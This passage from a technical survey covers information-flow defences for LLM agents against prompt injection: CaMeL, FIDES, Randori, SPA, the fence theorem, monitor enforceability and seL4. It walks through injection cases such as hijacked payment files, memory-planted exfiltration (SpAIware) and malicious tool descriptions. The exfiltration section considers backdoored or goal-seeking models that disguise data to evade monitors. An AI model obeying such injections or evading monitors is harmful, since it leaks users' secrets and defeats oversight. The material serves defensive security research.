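Turning on the policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's score. Randori with its checks on scored about as well as CaMeL without them. With only 16 tasks, the confidence intervals extend about 20 points or more in each direction, so small differences in the table mean little. The comparison is also not quite like for like, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planner may declare untrusted data trusted. When the planner could not do this, Randori's scores fell by 10 to 12 points but were still above CaMeL's.

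Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which checks the types of model-written programs before running them. Like CaMeL, it scored lower when its designers enabled the policies, falling from 15 out of 21 to 8 on the Slack tasks.

Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successes came with GPT-5.2, on the same task and attack. The user asks the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with his own payment request. The planner had relabelled the file's contents as trusted because the task required it. In the tests without relabelling, the attack failed, but the agent couldn't do the user's task either.

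Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 pairs by what it would take to stop the attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. Writing the plan first usually defeats these attacks without any label checks, so only the other 47 pairs test the labels.

Even this protection failed on a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With CaMeL's checks off, the planner never saw the file, but it wrote a program with a case for each tool, and the program carried out whatever the file said. In Girrens and Wang's test of SPA without label checks, 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded, all on this task.

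The experiments used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The label checks stopped the four successful attacks but nearly halved utility, because the checker rejected about half of all plans. These figures alone are a poor measure of the checks' value, because the attack plants instructions, which a finished plan mostly ignores even without the checks. The checks exist largely for attacks without instructions, such as a changed account number on an invoice.

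When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, SPA's later plans retrieved it from memory in about 90% of cases with label checks on. SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, which protects against malicious descriptions. The planner then plans with imaginary tools, and a separate step has to match them to real ones. This matching failed in about three quarters of the runs, and utility without label checks fell from 53% to 14%.

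### Attacks outside the benchmark

Costa and colleagues chose the tool knowledge attack because it had worked best against GPT-4o. It wasn't designed to defeat FIDES. An attacker who knows how a defence works would look for mislabelled data, badly written policies, or faults in the interpreter. In the runs that Garby and colleagues completed, CaMeL blocked every attack when its checks were on, although they had found by studying its code that its interpreter leaks secrets.

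The benchmark also detects only the attacker goals that it lists. Tallam and Miller describe a leak that such a list could miss, in which a program fetches a web page as many times as the value of a secret number. The page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the server log, although no request contains it. The scorer can also report attacks that didn't happen. It counted an attack on CaMeL as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word, and two of SPA's recorded failures came from plans that the checker had rejected before they ran.

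Attacks that stay in memory until a later request are rare in these tests. Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to several requests in a row and ran a version of SPA without label checks, in which later planners could read stored values. The attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They regard this as a weak test, because the attack wasn't written to last that long.

With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori resisted the attacks in all 141 runs on the 47 pairs that test the labels, but Garby and colleagues calculate that the true resistance rate could still be as low as 92.4%. That figure applies only to attacks like those in the sample.

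Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted in their tests if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The results therefore show how well the checks work when the labels cover every place an attack can come from. A company labelling its own mailboxes, shared folders and customer records has to guess where attacks will come from.

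## Controlled exceptions: release, approval and comparison with an uninjected agent

Alice's scheduling assistant violates noninterference when it does its job, because it tells strangers when she is free in response to their requests. Most useful agents similarly have to release some secrets and act on some untrusted text. A policy for such an agent consists of a general prohibition and a set of exceptions, and the exceptions are much harder to write. Whoever writes them decides what the agent is meant to do and can decide wrongly.

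### Releasing a secret on purpose

Declassification is the deliberate release of information. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a login program, which leaks a little about a password even when it rejects an attempt, because the attacker learns that the guess was wrong. They sort release policies by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when.

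One way to state the "what" is a definition called delimited release. The developer lists the expressions *E* whose values the program *P* may reveal. The program is secure if, for all starting states *s* and *t*,

*s* ≈ *t* and *e*(*s*) = *e*(*t*) for every *e* in *E* ⇒ *P*(*s*) ≈ *P*(*t*).

This is the two-run condition for noninterference with the added premise that the two runs agree on every expression in *E*. Suppose Ann's company is willing to let a bidder learn only whether the contract price exceeds 5 million dollars. Then *E* contains only "price > 5,000,000". The bidder must see the same mail at prices of 6 and 7 million, because both exceed 5 million, but his mail may differ between prices of 4 and 6 million.

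An expression can release much more than its author intended. If a policy releases a password's hash, a scrambled version that programmers often treat as safe to publish, the definition lets the program print the password itself when no other password has the same hash. In that case, two states with equal hashes also have equal passwords. Releasing whether the secret equals a guess causes a similar problem. Each answer reveals little, but someone who can choose the guesses can eventually learn the secret.

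Policies that answer the other three questions restrict the release in ways that *E* can't. Ownership labels answer the "who" question by recording the owner of each piece of data, and only the owner may release it. A "where" policy lets secrets reach the public only through a designated component. A "when" policy might release a software key only after the customer has paid, or require that extracting a secret take an impractically long time.

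Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal, for its logs, at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, he can collect all sixteen digits in four purchases without breaking the rule.

With delimited release, the developer has to list the intended releases for every task. If the list is too short, the agent can't finish its work, and if it's too long, an injected agent can release everything on it and still comply with the policy.

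### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Robust declassification addresses the credit card problem. It compares a passive attacker, who only watches the system, with an active one, who can also interfere with it. If the passive attacker can't distinguish two states that differ only in their secrets, the active attacker must not be able to either. This means an attacker can't make the system release more than it would have released without his interference.

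The trust check in Costa and colleagues' labelled loop works on this principle. Nobody has to list the permitted releases, because a release is treated as intended if it is free of outside influence. But the definition also accepts any leak that the attacker can't affect. For example, an assistant that mailed the contract to the entire address book every Monday because of a developer's mistake would pass.

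Alice's assistant, however, fails robust declassification, because a stranger learns when she is free by sending a meeting request but learns nothing about her calendar without sending a message. Dongol notes that robust declassification rejects even the assistant's intended plan unless somebody endorses the test for whether a message is a meeting request.

### Endorsement and small answers

Endorsing data means accepting it as trusted although it came from an untrusted source. Alice's developer could endorse the answer to "Is this message a meeting request?" and use it to determine whether to send the calendar. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a weaker form of robustness that allows this. It treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so the attacker's control over that value doesn't count against the program.

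That suggests testing an endorsement by asking whether every possible value of the endorsed data would lead to an acceptable result. For Alice, a "yes" sends her availability to whoever wrote and a "no" sends nothing, and she accepts either result. The text of a stranger's message would fail the test because it could contain an instruction to do almost anything.

Costa and colleagues build the size of an answer into its label. They order data types by how much information each can carry:

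bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

When the planner asks the quarantined model a question, it specifies the type of the answer, such as a Boolean (true or false), an enumeration (a choice from a fixed list) or a string (any text), and the program lets the model generate only text of that type. An answer to "Does anyone request a meeting?" then has the label (untrusted, public, bool). A policy can let such an answer influence a consequential call while refusing a string from the same email. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so the outsider gets at most one bit of influence from a yes or no, and about 1.6 bits from a choice among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email.

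One bit is too little to hold an injected instruction, but it can still decide something important. If the question is "Has our lawyer asked for the contract?", a false "yes" makes the program send out the whole document. The type limits how much information the outsider can send, but not what the program does with it. The outsider can also send more bits if the planner asks many questions.

Garby and colleagues object that this kind of exception is hard to audit. When a policy admits a Boolean because it is small, a reviewer looking at the run can't tell whether it was the harmless answer the designers had in mind or a real leak. Their language, LLMbda, requires an explicit endorse operation for each exception, so a reviewer can find it in the code.

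An explicit exception can still be a mistake. Both successful attacks on the agent Randori went through a payment file that its planner had endorsed. Afterwards, investigators can use the record to find exactly which step let the attacker in.

### Asking the user

The person whose intentions matter can also approve or refuse a call when the agent makes it. Whether she approves a tool or a particular call matters a great deal. Dongol compares the two in an agent that works through Alice's mail. In each round, the agent reads an email and sends a reply that Alice has approved. Every send needs an approval, and the agent's memory also holds private data that it should never send.

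Suppose the approval covers the next use of the send tool, with any content. Alice approves her reply, but before the agent sends it, the model obeys an attacker's email telling it to send the private data. The monitor finds a valid approval and lets the agent send the private data. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply.

When Alice approves the exact text of her reply, the injected call goes through only if the private data is identical to that text. Dongol proves that if injections can only call the send tool and the model doesn't obey them forever, the agent eventually sends every approved reply and nothing else, so an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing extra.

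Even then, if the private data matches the reply, the injected call sends it one step early, and an attacker who can time the messages learns that the two are equal. This leak is tiny compared with losing the data, but it means that the proof holds only for observers who cannot time the messages.

Approving exact calls is more work for the user. Costa and colleagues warn that confirmation prompts can lead to fatigue and to social engineering, in which an attacker talks the user into agreeing. They don't measure either effect, so their paper doesn't show how many prompts a person can handle before she stops reading them. Remembering answers, as GAAP does, reduces the number of prompts, but each remembered answer also covers future calls that Ann hasn't seen, which brings back some of the weakness of approving a whole tool.

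Dongol's proof treats the reply that Alice approves as a trusted input, so it does not cover how she came to approve it. If the quarantined model drafted the reply from a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced the wording. The monitor will enforce her decision exactly, even if someone has misled her.

### Comparing the agent with its uninjected self

Dongol's relative security takes the exceptions from the task. It applies to agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A language model then carries out the steps that need one, such as summarising an email, and may obey instructions in the text it reads. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text, and treats whatever the reference agent reveals as intended.

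Two runs of an agent leak the pair of secrets (σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) if they contain those secrets, the attacker sends the same inputs in both, and he observes different things. Write leak(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) for this. The agent is relatively secure if, for all its runs *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>,

leak(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ leak(*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) for some reference runs *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>

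that start with the same memory and the same trusted inputs. The attacker must send the same thing in both reference runs, but it needn't be what he sent to the real agent.

That freedom lets Alice's assistant pass. Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model obeys. The attacker can now tell a calendar with Tuesday free from one with Thursday free. He could have learned the same from the reference agent by sending a genuine meeting request, so the injection gave him no extra information.

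The assistant that also gives away a reset code fails relative security. Two runs with different codes look different to the attacker, but no email makes the reference agent reveal the code, so the leak comes from the injection alone. The other assistant passes, although the model obeyed the planted text in both cases.

Dongol proves that if the uninjected reference discloses at most some function of the secrets, such as the calendar alone, then a relatively secure agent discloses no more than that. A reviewer can therefore examine the plan as if prompt injection didn't exist and apply the result to the relatively secure agent.

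The plan is therefore the written record of what the user wanted. If the planner misunderstood Alice and wrote a plan that sends her calendar to a mailing list, the reference sends it too, so sending it does not violate relative security. Dongol assumes that the planner is correct.

The definition also has a gap, which he points out himself. Suppose a plan reads one guess from the attacker and replies whether it matches a secret code, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The agent passes because, for any two codes, the attacker could have told them apart in the reference by guessing one of them. But a single reference run reveals only whether one guess was right. Sabelfeld and Sands find the same weakness in policies that release the result of a comparison. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this agent because it fixes in advance which input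 the reference receives for each input to the real agent, whatever the secrets are.

Under relative security, making the monitor stricter can also cause an agent that passed to fail. Suppose the plan deliberately emails a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent also fetch a web address containing the same secret. The agent passes because the uninjected reference reveals the secret too. If the company then removes the email tool, the reference reveals nothing, and the agent fails because of the web request.

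### The fence theorem

Dongol's main positive result concerns a monitor that takes tools away. In his example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. It can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's server with the account number attached. The plan contains no web request, so the reference reveals nothing, whereas an agent that follows the instruction leaks the account number.

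A fence is a monitor that revokes a fixed set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. The fence theorem states that the agent is relatively secure if the set includes every tool that an injection can call and the monitor never restores those tools. The theorem holds for any plan, any injected text and any schedule of when the model obeys that text, provided that the schedule is fixed in advance and each injection is a single call.

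The proof compares the real agent with the uninjected reference agent step by step. When the real agent obeys an injected instruction, the monitor denies the call, the attacker sees nothing, and the plan does not advance, while the reference agent waits. Every other step belongs to the plan, and the monitor treats it the same way for both agents. The attacker therefore sees exactly what he would have seen from the reference agent. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

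This works only if the attacker cannot see the denial. In another of his cases, an injection requests an internal tool that a secret user setting either allows or blocks. If the attacker sees an error message when the monitor refuses, they learn the setting.

The theorem doesn't help with Alice's meeting replies, because the assistant has to send mail after reading a stranger's request. Blocking the send tool would stop both the injections and the replies. Losing the replies wouldn't violate relative security, because the uninjected reference agent is under the same block and can't reply either. Even a monitor that denied every call would satisfy relative security, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

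### Why a later fence fails

The fence can also be a step of the plan, in the form of a lock that withdraws the send tool for the rest of the run. The order of the steps then decides what an injected call can reach:

| Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, lock | the secret, and anything already in memory |
| Read the email, lock, read the secret | anything already in memory |
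| Lock, then read the email | nothing |

The middle row is the easiest to get wrong. The lock comes before the secret, but the agent may have kept data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email, before the lock applies. The monitor can close this gap by applying the lock as part of the read, provided that the text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.

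Restoring revoked tools can make the agent vulnerable again. Dongol describes an agent that reads a confidential report each day, posts it to Alice's private workspace, and then reads an email. Each new report restores the send tool, and reading the email revokes it. On the second day, the first day's email is still in the model's conversation when the tool is restored, and the model follows its instructions and sends out the new report. The fix is to restore tools only when the model starts a new conversation.

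A new conversation must not carry over untrusted text from earlier ones. In SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, a web page made the model store an instruction in its long-term memory, which the system loaded into every later conversation. The instruction made the model display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. In Dongol's model of the attack, the monitor treats loading the memory as part of starting the conversation, and restores the image tool even though the planted instruction is back. Treating the memory as untrusted text prevents this, but the agent then loses the image tool whenever it loads its memory.

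Which tools are revoked matters as much as when. A malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions that tell the model to misuse a tool from an honest server. Revoking only the malicious server's tools doesn't prevent this.

### Outside the theorem

All of this depends on a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the ordinary agent loop, the model chooses each call after seeing the last result, so there is no fixed plan and no reference agent to compare the running agent with. Agents that write their program first, as CaMeL's planner does, come much closer to Dongol's model.

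The limit to single calls also matters. In one of his cases, the planted text acts as a small program that makes no call. It overwrites the variable holding the email with a secret, so the plan, which was going to send the email back to its author, sends the secret instead. The fence does not block this because the call belongs to the plan. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes prevents the leak, if the fence also covers any calls and reads they make.

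Dongol leaves out side channels, and the fence theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can time the agent's steps. The theorem's observer sees the content and order of messages. The definition compares only runs in which the observer receives the same number of messages between reads, so it can miss a secret that changes that number. The theorem also excludes models that use a secret or the monitor's refusals to decide when to obey, and tools whose replies depend on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

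Relative security does not cover hijacking that leaks nothing. If a planted instruction makes the assistant delete Ann's calendar or pay the outsider's invoice, the action doesn't depend on her secrets, and the outsider learns nothing about them. An agent that obeys such instructions can therefore still be relatively secure. A fence would block both calls if its author had included the calendar and payment tools.

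## Which policies can be enforced, and what a proof of one covers

A monitor can enforce the fence during a run by refusing certain tools once the agent has read untrusted text. The fence guarantees relative security, which a monitor can't check directly because it compares the agent's behavior with runs that never took place. Information-flow policies generally pair a property that someone wants with a cruder rule that implies it.

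### What a monitor can decide

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do later, or what it would have done with other inputs.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. The monitor checks each run separately, so the policy must be a test that every run has to pass on its own. If an unfinished run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too, because the program might stop at that point and never correct the violation. A run that fails must also do so after a finite number of steps, since otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could step in. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties.

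"Never call send_mail" is a safety property. So is an access matrix, even one whose rights change during the run, because a violation is an attempt to act without the right to do so. Rules about history are also safety properties, such as Schneider's example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It allows everything until the first file read and refuses to send afterwards. A fence works the same way, with untrusted text in place of the file.

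A rule that every customer must eventually get an answer is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the answer may still come, so no step shows that the rule has been broken. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property, but a monitor can't always enforce a deadline. A rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than ten seconds is broken at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent this because it can't stop the clock. So a monitor of this kind can enforce only some safety properties.

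Monitors for agents usually return an error message and let the model try something else. Schneider found that letting the model try again doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that may also insert actions can enforce some additional policies, but it still observes only one run.

### Why noninterference is out of reach

Noninterference compares pairs of runs, and a monitor observes only one run of any pair.

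Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave this kind of policy a general definition. Let *T* be the set of all runs that a system can have. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if

*T* ⊆ *P*.

A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable systems, each of them a set of runs, and the system satisfies it if

*T* ∈ **H**.

Under a hyperproperty, one run may be acceptable only because another run exists. For example, noninterference requires each run to have a partner that looks the same to the observer and contains no secret inputs. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty that no set of acceptable runs could express. Engineers use temporal logics to write specifications for automatic checking, but the standard ones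 refer to one run at a time and so can't express noninterference either. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposed logics that can refer to several runs at once.

Halting more runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every run whose output differs from the secret leaves only runs that were acceptable before, but the system then always reveals the bit.

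Monitors meant to prevent information flow therefore enforce a safety property that is stricter than necessary. "Send nothing after reading a file" is a crude example, and the labelled loop, FIDES and the fence are more refined ones.

### Judging a program before it runs

Many agents write programs, and a gatekeeper could read a program before allowing it to run. The code determines every run, so the gatekeeper has information that a monitor lacks. Schneider left open how much enforcement power this adds. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves some limits on that power, mostly by combining classical results from the theory of computation.

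His gatekeeper may use any finite set of rules, provided that each verdict comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For "this program takes a forbidden action", the certificate could be the number of steps after which it does so. To check it, the gatekeeper runs the program for that many steps. The programs may use any amount of time and memory. For three requirements, the theorem settles whether certificates can exist for all the programs that break the requirement, and for all those that meet it:

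| Requirement | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

Like Harrison and colleagues' proof about leaking rights, the argument rests on the halting problem, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every computation *M*, whether *M* ever finishes. For any *M*, we can write a program that runs *M* and, if *M* finishes, mails the contract to the outsider. This program is safe exactly when *M* runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, we could determine whether *M* finishes by running it while searching for a certificate that the program is safe, because either *M* would finish or the search would find a certificate. Since no such procedure exists, some safe programs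 have no certificate.

A program could also search the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and send the contract if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to settle for centuries.

The same argument applies to certifying that a program keeps a secret and to certifying that it leaks one. Let the secret be a single bit. One program runs *M* and publishes the bit if *M* finishes, so it keeps the secret exactly when *M* runs forever. A second program publishes 0 at once if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it runs *M* first and publishes 0 only if *M* finishes. This program leaks exactly when *M* runs forever, because it then publishes 0 for one value of the secret and nothing for the other. If every secure program had a certificate, or every leaking one did, we could again solve the halting problem.

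That second half depends on counting silence as a leak. Under the termination-insensitive form of noninterference, which compares two runs only if both finish, two finished runs with different outputs are a certificate of a leak. Compliance still has no certificate in general. Pérez-Acle says that his results apply to one model of the observer and would change under another.

### What a time limit changes

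If every program must stop after *T* steps, the gatekeeper can answer all these questions by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct gatekeeper can't do much better in the worst case. Given any gatekeeper, one can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. It takes the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so any verdict that arrives comfortably before the limit is wrong. To be right about this program, the gatekeeper must take about as long as running it would. A gatekeeper that is much faster on every program must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict.

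A similar construction works without the time limit. A program can search for a certificate of its own safety and take the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rules never certify an unsafe program, they can't certify this one, so it never acts and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. Lengthening the rules doesn't remove the problem, because the same construction produces an uncertified safe program for each longer version.

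### The list in the middle

A company doesn't need a verdict on every possible program. It has a set *O* of programs that it must be able to run, and these lie inside the set *P* of all permitted programs. The gatekeeper needs a list *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

and a procedure that always determines whether a program is on it. The list admits everything necessary and nothing forbidden, and it may omit any number of harmless programs. The obstacle returns only if the company insists on admitting all of *P*.

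Such lists are already in use. The Linux kernel accepts certain extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe. Girrens and Wang's six kinds of planning step serve the same purpose for agents, because a checker can trace labels through any plan built from them. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest lists on small finite models, where exact answers are available for comparison. A list that admitted only models with no forbidden action anywhere kept 71.9% of the safe three-state models but 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. The matching list for confidentiality, which admitted only models that published nothing, kept 35.3% and 10.9% respectively.

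He also tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24, while running each for 128 steps or more missed none at any length. But when he tested eight gatekeepers on programs written against a particular gatekeeper, only the one that ran the programs for the whole time limit was ever right.

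For confidentiality, longer tests didn't remove every error. At every limit of 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the secure programs, depending on their length. In the traced cases, the program published the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two values of the secret, so the outputs never matched when the test stopped.

Random strings of instructions don't resemble the programs that agents write, so these rates are of little use for judging an office assistant. The adversarial case also matters more for agents than the word "rare" suggests, because a model following injected instructions, or one with goals of its own, may write programs to get past the gatekeeper. But if the gatekeeper rejects whatever is not on the list, such a program doesn't run. The company then loses some useful programs because of the theorem, but no security. The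 theorem would weaken security only if the company allowed every program that it couldn't show to be harmful.

Most agent monitors check tool calls one at a time, without access to a whole program. For this setting, Pérez-Acle reports a 2026 result by Ray that closely matches Schneider's. A fixed gate in front of the tools can enforce a policy if and only if it is a safety policy, it does not forbid everything, and the gate can recognise which beginnings of a run the policy accepts.

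### A proof about a real kernel

A monitor may be unable to enforce noninterference, but engineers can prove it for a fixed system. The largest example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory, running programs and the messages between them. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel controls information flow between partitions, the separate compartments into which it divides a machine.

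An administrator decides which partitions may send data to which others. The theorem states that after every step, a partition's contents depend only on its earlier contents, the schedule that all partitions share, and the partition that was running, if the policy allows that partition to send it data. The proof holds even if every program in the partitions is malicious, cooperates with the others and knows the kernel's code. A whole copy of Linux can run unverified inside a partition, and so could a language model.

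Murray and colleagues' proof doesn't conflict with the gatekeeper theorem. It is about one fixed program, the kernel, which prevents every other program from reaching beyond its partition, so they didn't need to sort programs into safe and unsafe ones.

The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code and is itself 27,756 lines long, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle. It took 51 person-months, on top of about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the C code behaves as its specification describes. Murray and colleagues proved the information-flow property for the specification, which is far simpler than the code, and then used the earlier proof to show that the property also holds for the code.

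That last step can fail for secrecy, as the system with the secret bit shows. If the specification lets the kernel choose freely between two visible results, an implementation could satisfy it by choosing according to a secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to rewrite the specification so that no free choice was visible to any program, which took about 23 of the 51 months.

The proof uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program that gives up its capability could learn whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues kept the code unchanged and required administrators, when setting up the system, to place a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary where no program can delete it. They also required administrators to disable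 all hardware interrupts except the timer, so drivers must poll their devices.

The theorem doesn't cover the timing of events. A partition can overrun its time slice by calling the kernel just before the slice ends, and partitions that share a processor cache can affect each other's speed. Murray and colleagues argue that no one can fully remove these timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that each deployment must decide how much speed to give up to narrow them. The proof also assumes a single processor, hardware that behaves as modelled, devices that can't write directly to memory, and correct start-up code, compiler and assembly code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof that the kernel's compiled code implements the C program correctly, which greatly reduces reliance on the compiler.

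Ann's company could put the model in one partition and the monitor in another, and let the model's partition send data only to the monitor's. The kernel would then guarantee two of Anderson's requirements, that the agent can't tamper with the monitor and can't go around it. But the kernel tracks partitions, not documents, so like any operating system it can't tell a summary from the contract. The protection that Garby and colleagues proved for their LLMbda interpreter works at the level of documents and conversations, but it relies on an operating system to run the interpreter correctly.

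### Are deterministic boundaries necessary and sufficient?

Bhattarai and Vu make a stronger claim about agents. They argue that training can never secure the boundary between commands and data, so authorization requires fixed checks outside the model, and that their architecture, Trinity, is sufficient. Trinity combines the finite list of actions described earlier with labels on data and a separation between the component that reads untrusted documents and the one that carries out actions.

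They argue against relying on training because nothing in the model's single stream of text proves where a passage came from, so an attacker can imitate any wording that the model treats as a sign of authority. They state as a theorem that some text will therefore make the model follow an untrusted passage with non-zero probability. The proof is a sketch, and its main step, that any boundary learned from content can be forged, is close to the conclusion. The theorem also gives no lower bound on the probability. A language model that samples its words gives some small chance to almost any reply, so "non-zero" could mean one failure in ten or one in a trillion.

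The necessity claim then follows almost directly from the goal, which is that forbidden actions never happen whatever the attacker writes. A component that usually complies can't guarantee that. People who disagree with Bhattarai and Vu will mostly disagree about the goal, because they may think a sufficiently low failure rate is good enough, as it is for much of ordinary security. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a 5% attack success rate is no comfort when a single success can expose a password. This argument is persuasive at 5% and less so at much lower rates.

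The sufficiency claim is narrow. For actions, it is the theorem about the finite list, which covers only tools that the checker mediates, and for data it covers only labelled channels. If the checker is also correct and contains no language model, the conclusion is hardly in doubt, because it restates the assumption that the checker blocks every denied action. The important question is whether the conditions hold.

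Complete mediation, the requirement that every action pass the check, is the harder one to verify, because examining the monitor can't confirm it. In Schneider's two-state example, the rule against sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way of sending, and he warns that some of these may lie "deep within the bowels" of the system. If Ann's company added a tool that previews links, the tool might send a request to an outside server without the agent calling anything named "send", and no policy would mention that request.

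Labelled channels raise the same problem for data. Trinity labels memory, tool results and the channels where users read replies. But Bhattarai and Vu don't claim to clean the model's free-form text, and the requirement that a reply draw only on sources its reader may see is optional. If Ann pastes an unchecked reply into a message to a customer, any restricted data in it reaches the customer.

The example also shows how much a policy's protection depends on its exceptions. The sample actions for a research assistant include Declassify, which releases confidential data, and the sample email rule allows confidential content after a Declassify. A prompt-injected model could propose Declassify and then the email. Whether the theft succeeds would depend on who has to approve the release. A policy that approved it automatically would satisfy the theorem without preventing the theft.

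Bhattarai and Vu accept that Trinity doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions. They propose targets for testing the design, including no forbidden calls on injection benchmarks, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a drop of less than 10% in completed tasks. With their checks on, CaMeL and SPA had drops in completed tasks far larger than 10%.

### What a proof takes for granted

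Murray and colleagues list three reasons why published security proofs have failed in the past. The proof contained a mistake, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property didn't mean what people thought it meant. Proof assistants have made mistakes in the proof itself very unlikely. The other two remain, and the same assumptions turn up in a kernel and in an agent:

| Assumption | In the seL4 proof | For an agent behind a monitor |
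|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the check | Programs reach memory and devices only as the kernel allows | No tool, command line or network connection bypasses the monitor |
| Labels are correct | Each piece of memory belongs to the partition that the administrator intended | Tool wrappers mark every result with its true source and readers |
| The policy is correct | The permitted flows between partitions are the intended ones | The permitted calls and the exceptions are the intended ones |
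| The enforcement code is correct | Proved for the C code, assumed for assembly and start-up code | Assumed for most agent systems, proved for a few components |
| The configuration matches the theorem | Only the timer interrupt is on, and spare capabilities are in place | The agent can't edit the rules, and its passwords give it no rights beyond them |
| Hardware and lower layers work as modelled | Processor and memory | Processor, operating system, mail server and login service |
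| The observer sees only what the theorem includes | Stored data but not timing | Usually the content and order of messages but not timing |

A mistake in any row can void the guarantee without producing an error message. The last row concerns covert channels, which even a careful policy cannot close.

Labels and configuration are easier to handle in the seL4 proof than for an agent. An initial program hands out the capabilities, sets up the channels between partitions and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that point on, and the channels can't change afterwards, so an administrator has to check the set-up only once. An agent's environment changes whenever someone connects a mailbox, installs a tool or shares a folder. Each change adds routes for data and labels that someone has to get right, and a proof about the earlier set of tools doesn't cover them.

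## Exfiltration: limiting what an untrusted model can send out

Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES protect the planner from outsiders but assume that the planner itself is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes the same assumption, but GAAP does not. If the model pursues an aim of its own, or someone built a backdoor into it during training, the plan it writes before any outside data arrives may already be an attack.

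If the model is itself an untrusted source, every reply is untrusted from the start, and the trust check in the labelled loop should deny every payment and deletion that a person hasn't approved. The reader check works much better against such a model, because the model's output carries the label of everything it has read, regardless of the model's goals. However, the label doesn't cover anything the model memorised in training, because that never entered the conversation as a document.

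Data is harder to trace from outside the agent. *Kairos* monitors the files and network requests that cross the edge of a virtual machine, and it can't follow a value through an agent that deliberately encodes it. Its rules about where data came from therefore assume that the agent doesn't disguise values. If the agent does, only confinement still holds, meaning that no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it and refused effects are never visible outside. In the strictest setting, where the monitor releases only what the policy clearly admits, agents completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. They completed about twice as many when a language model ruled on doubtful cases, but a hostile agent can try to mislead that model.

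The remaining option is to limit what the model can read and where it can write. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples. AirGapAgent restricts the private data that enters a conversation, and IsolateGPT keeps applications apart and controls how they communicate. Limits on reading work as long as the task doesn't need the secret. If it does, preventing a leak depends on controlling where the model can write.

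### Lampson's confinement problem

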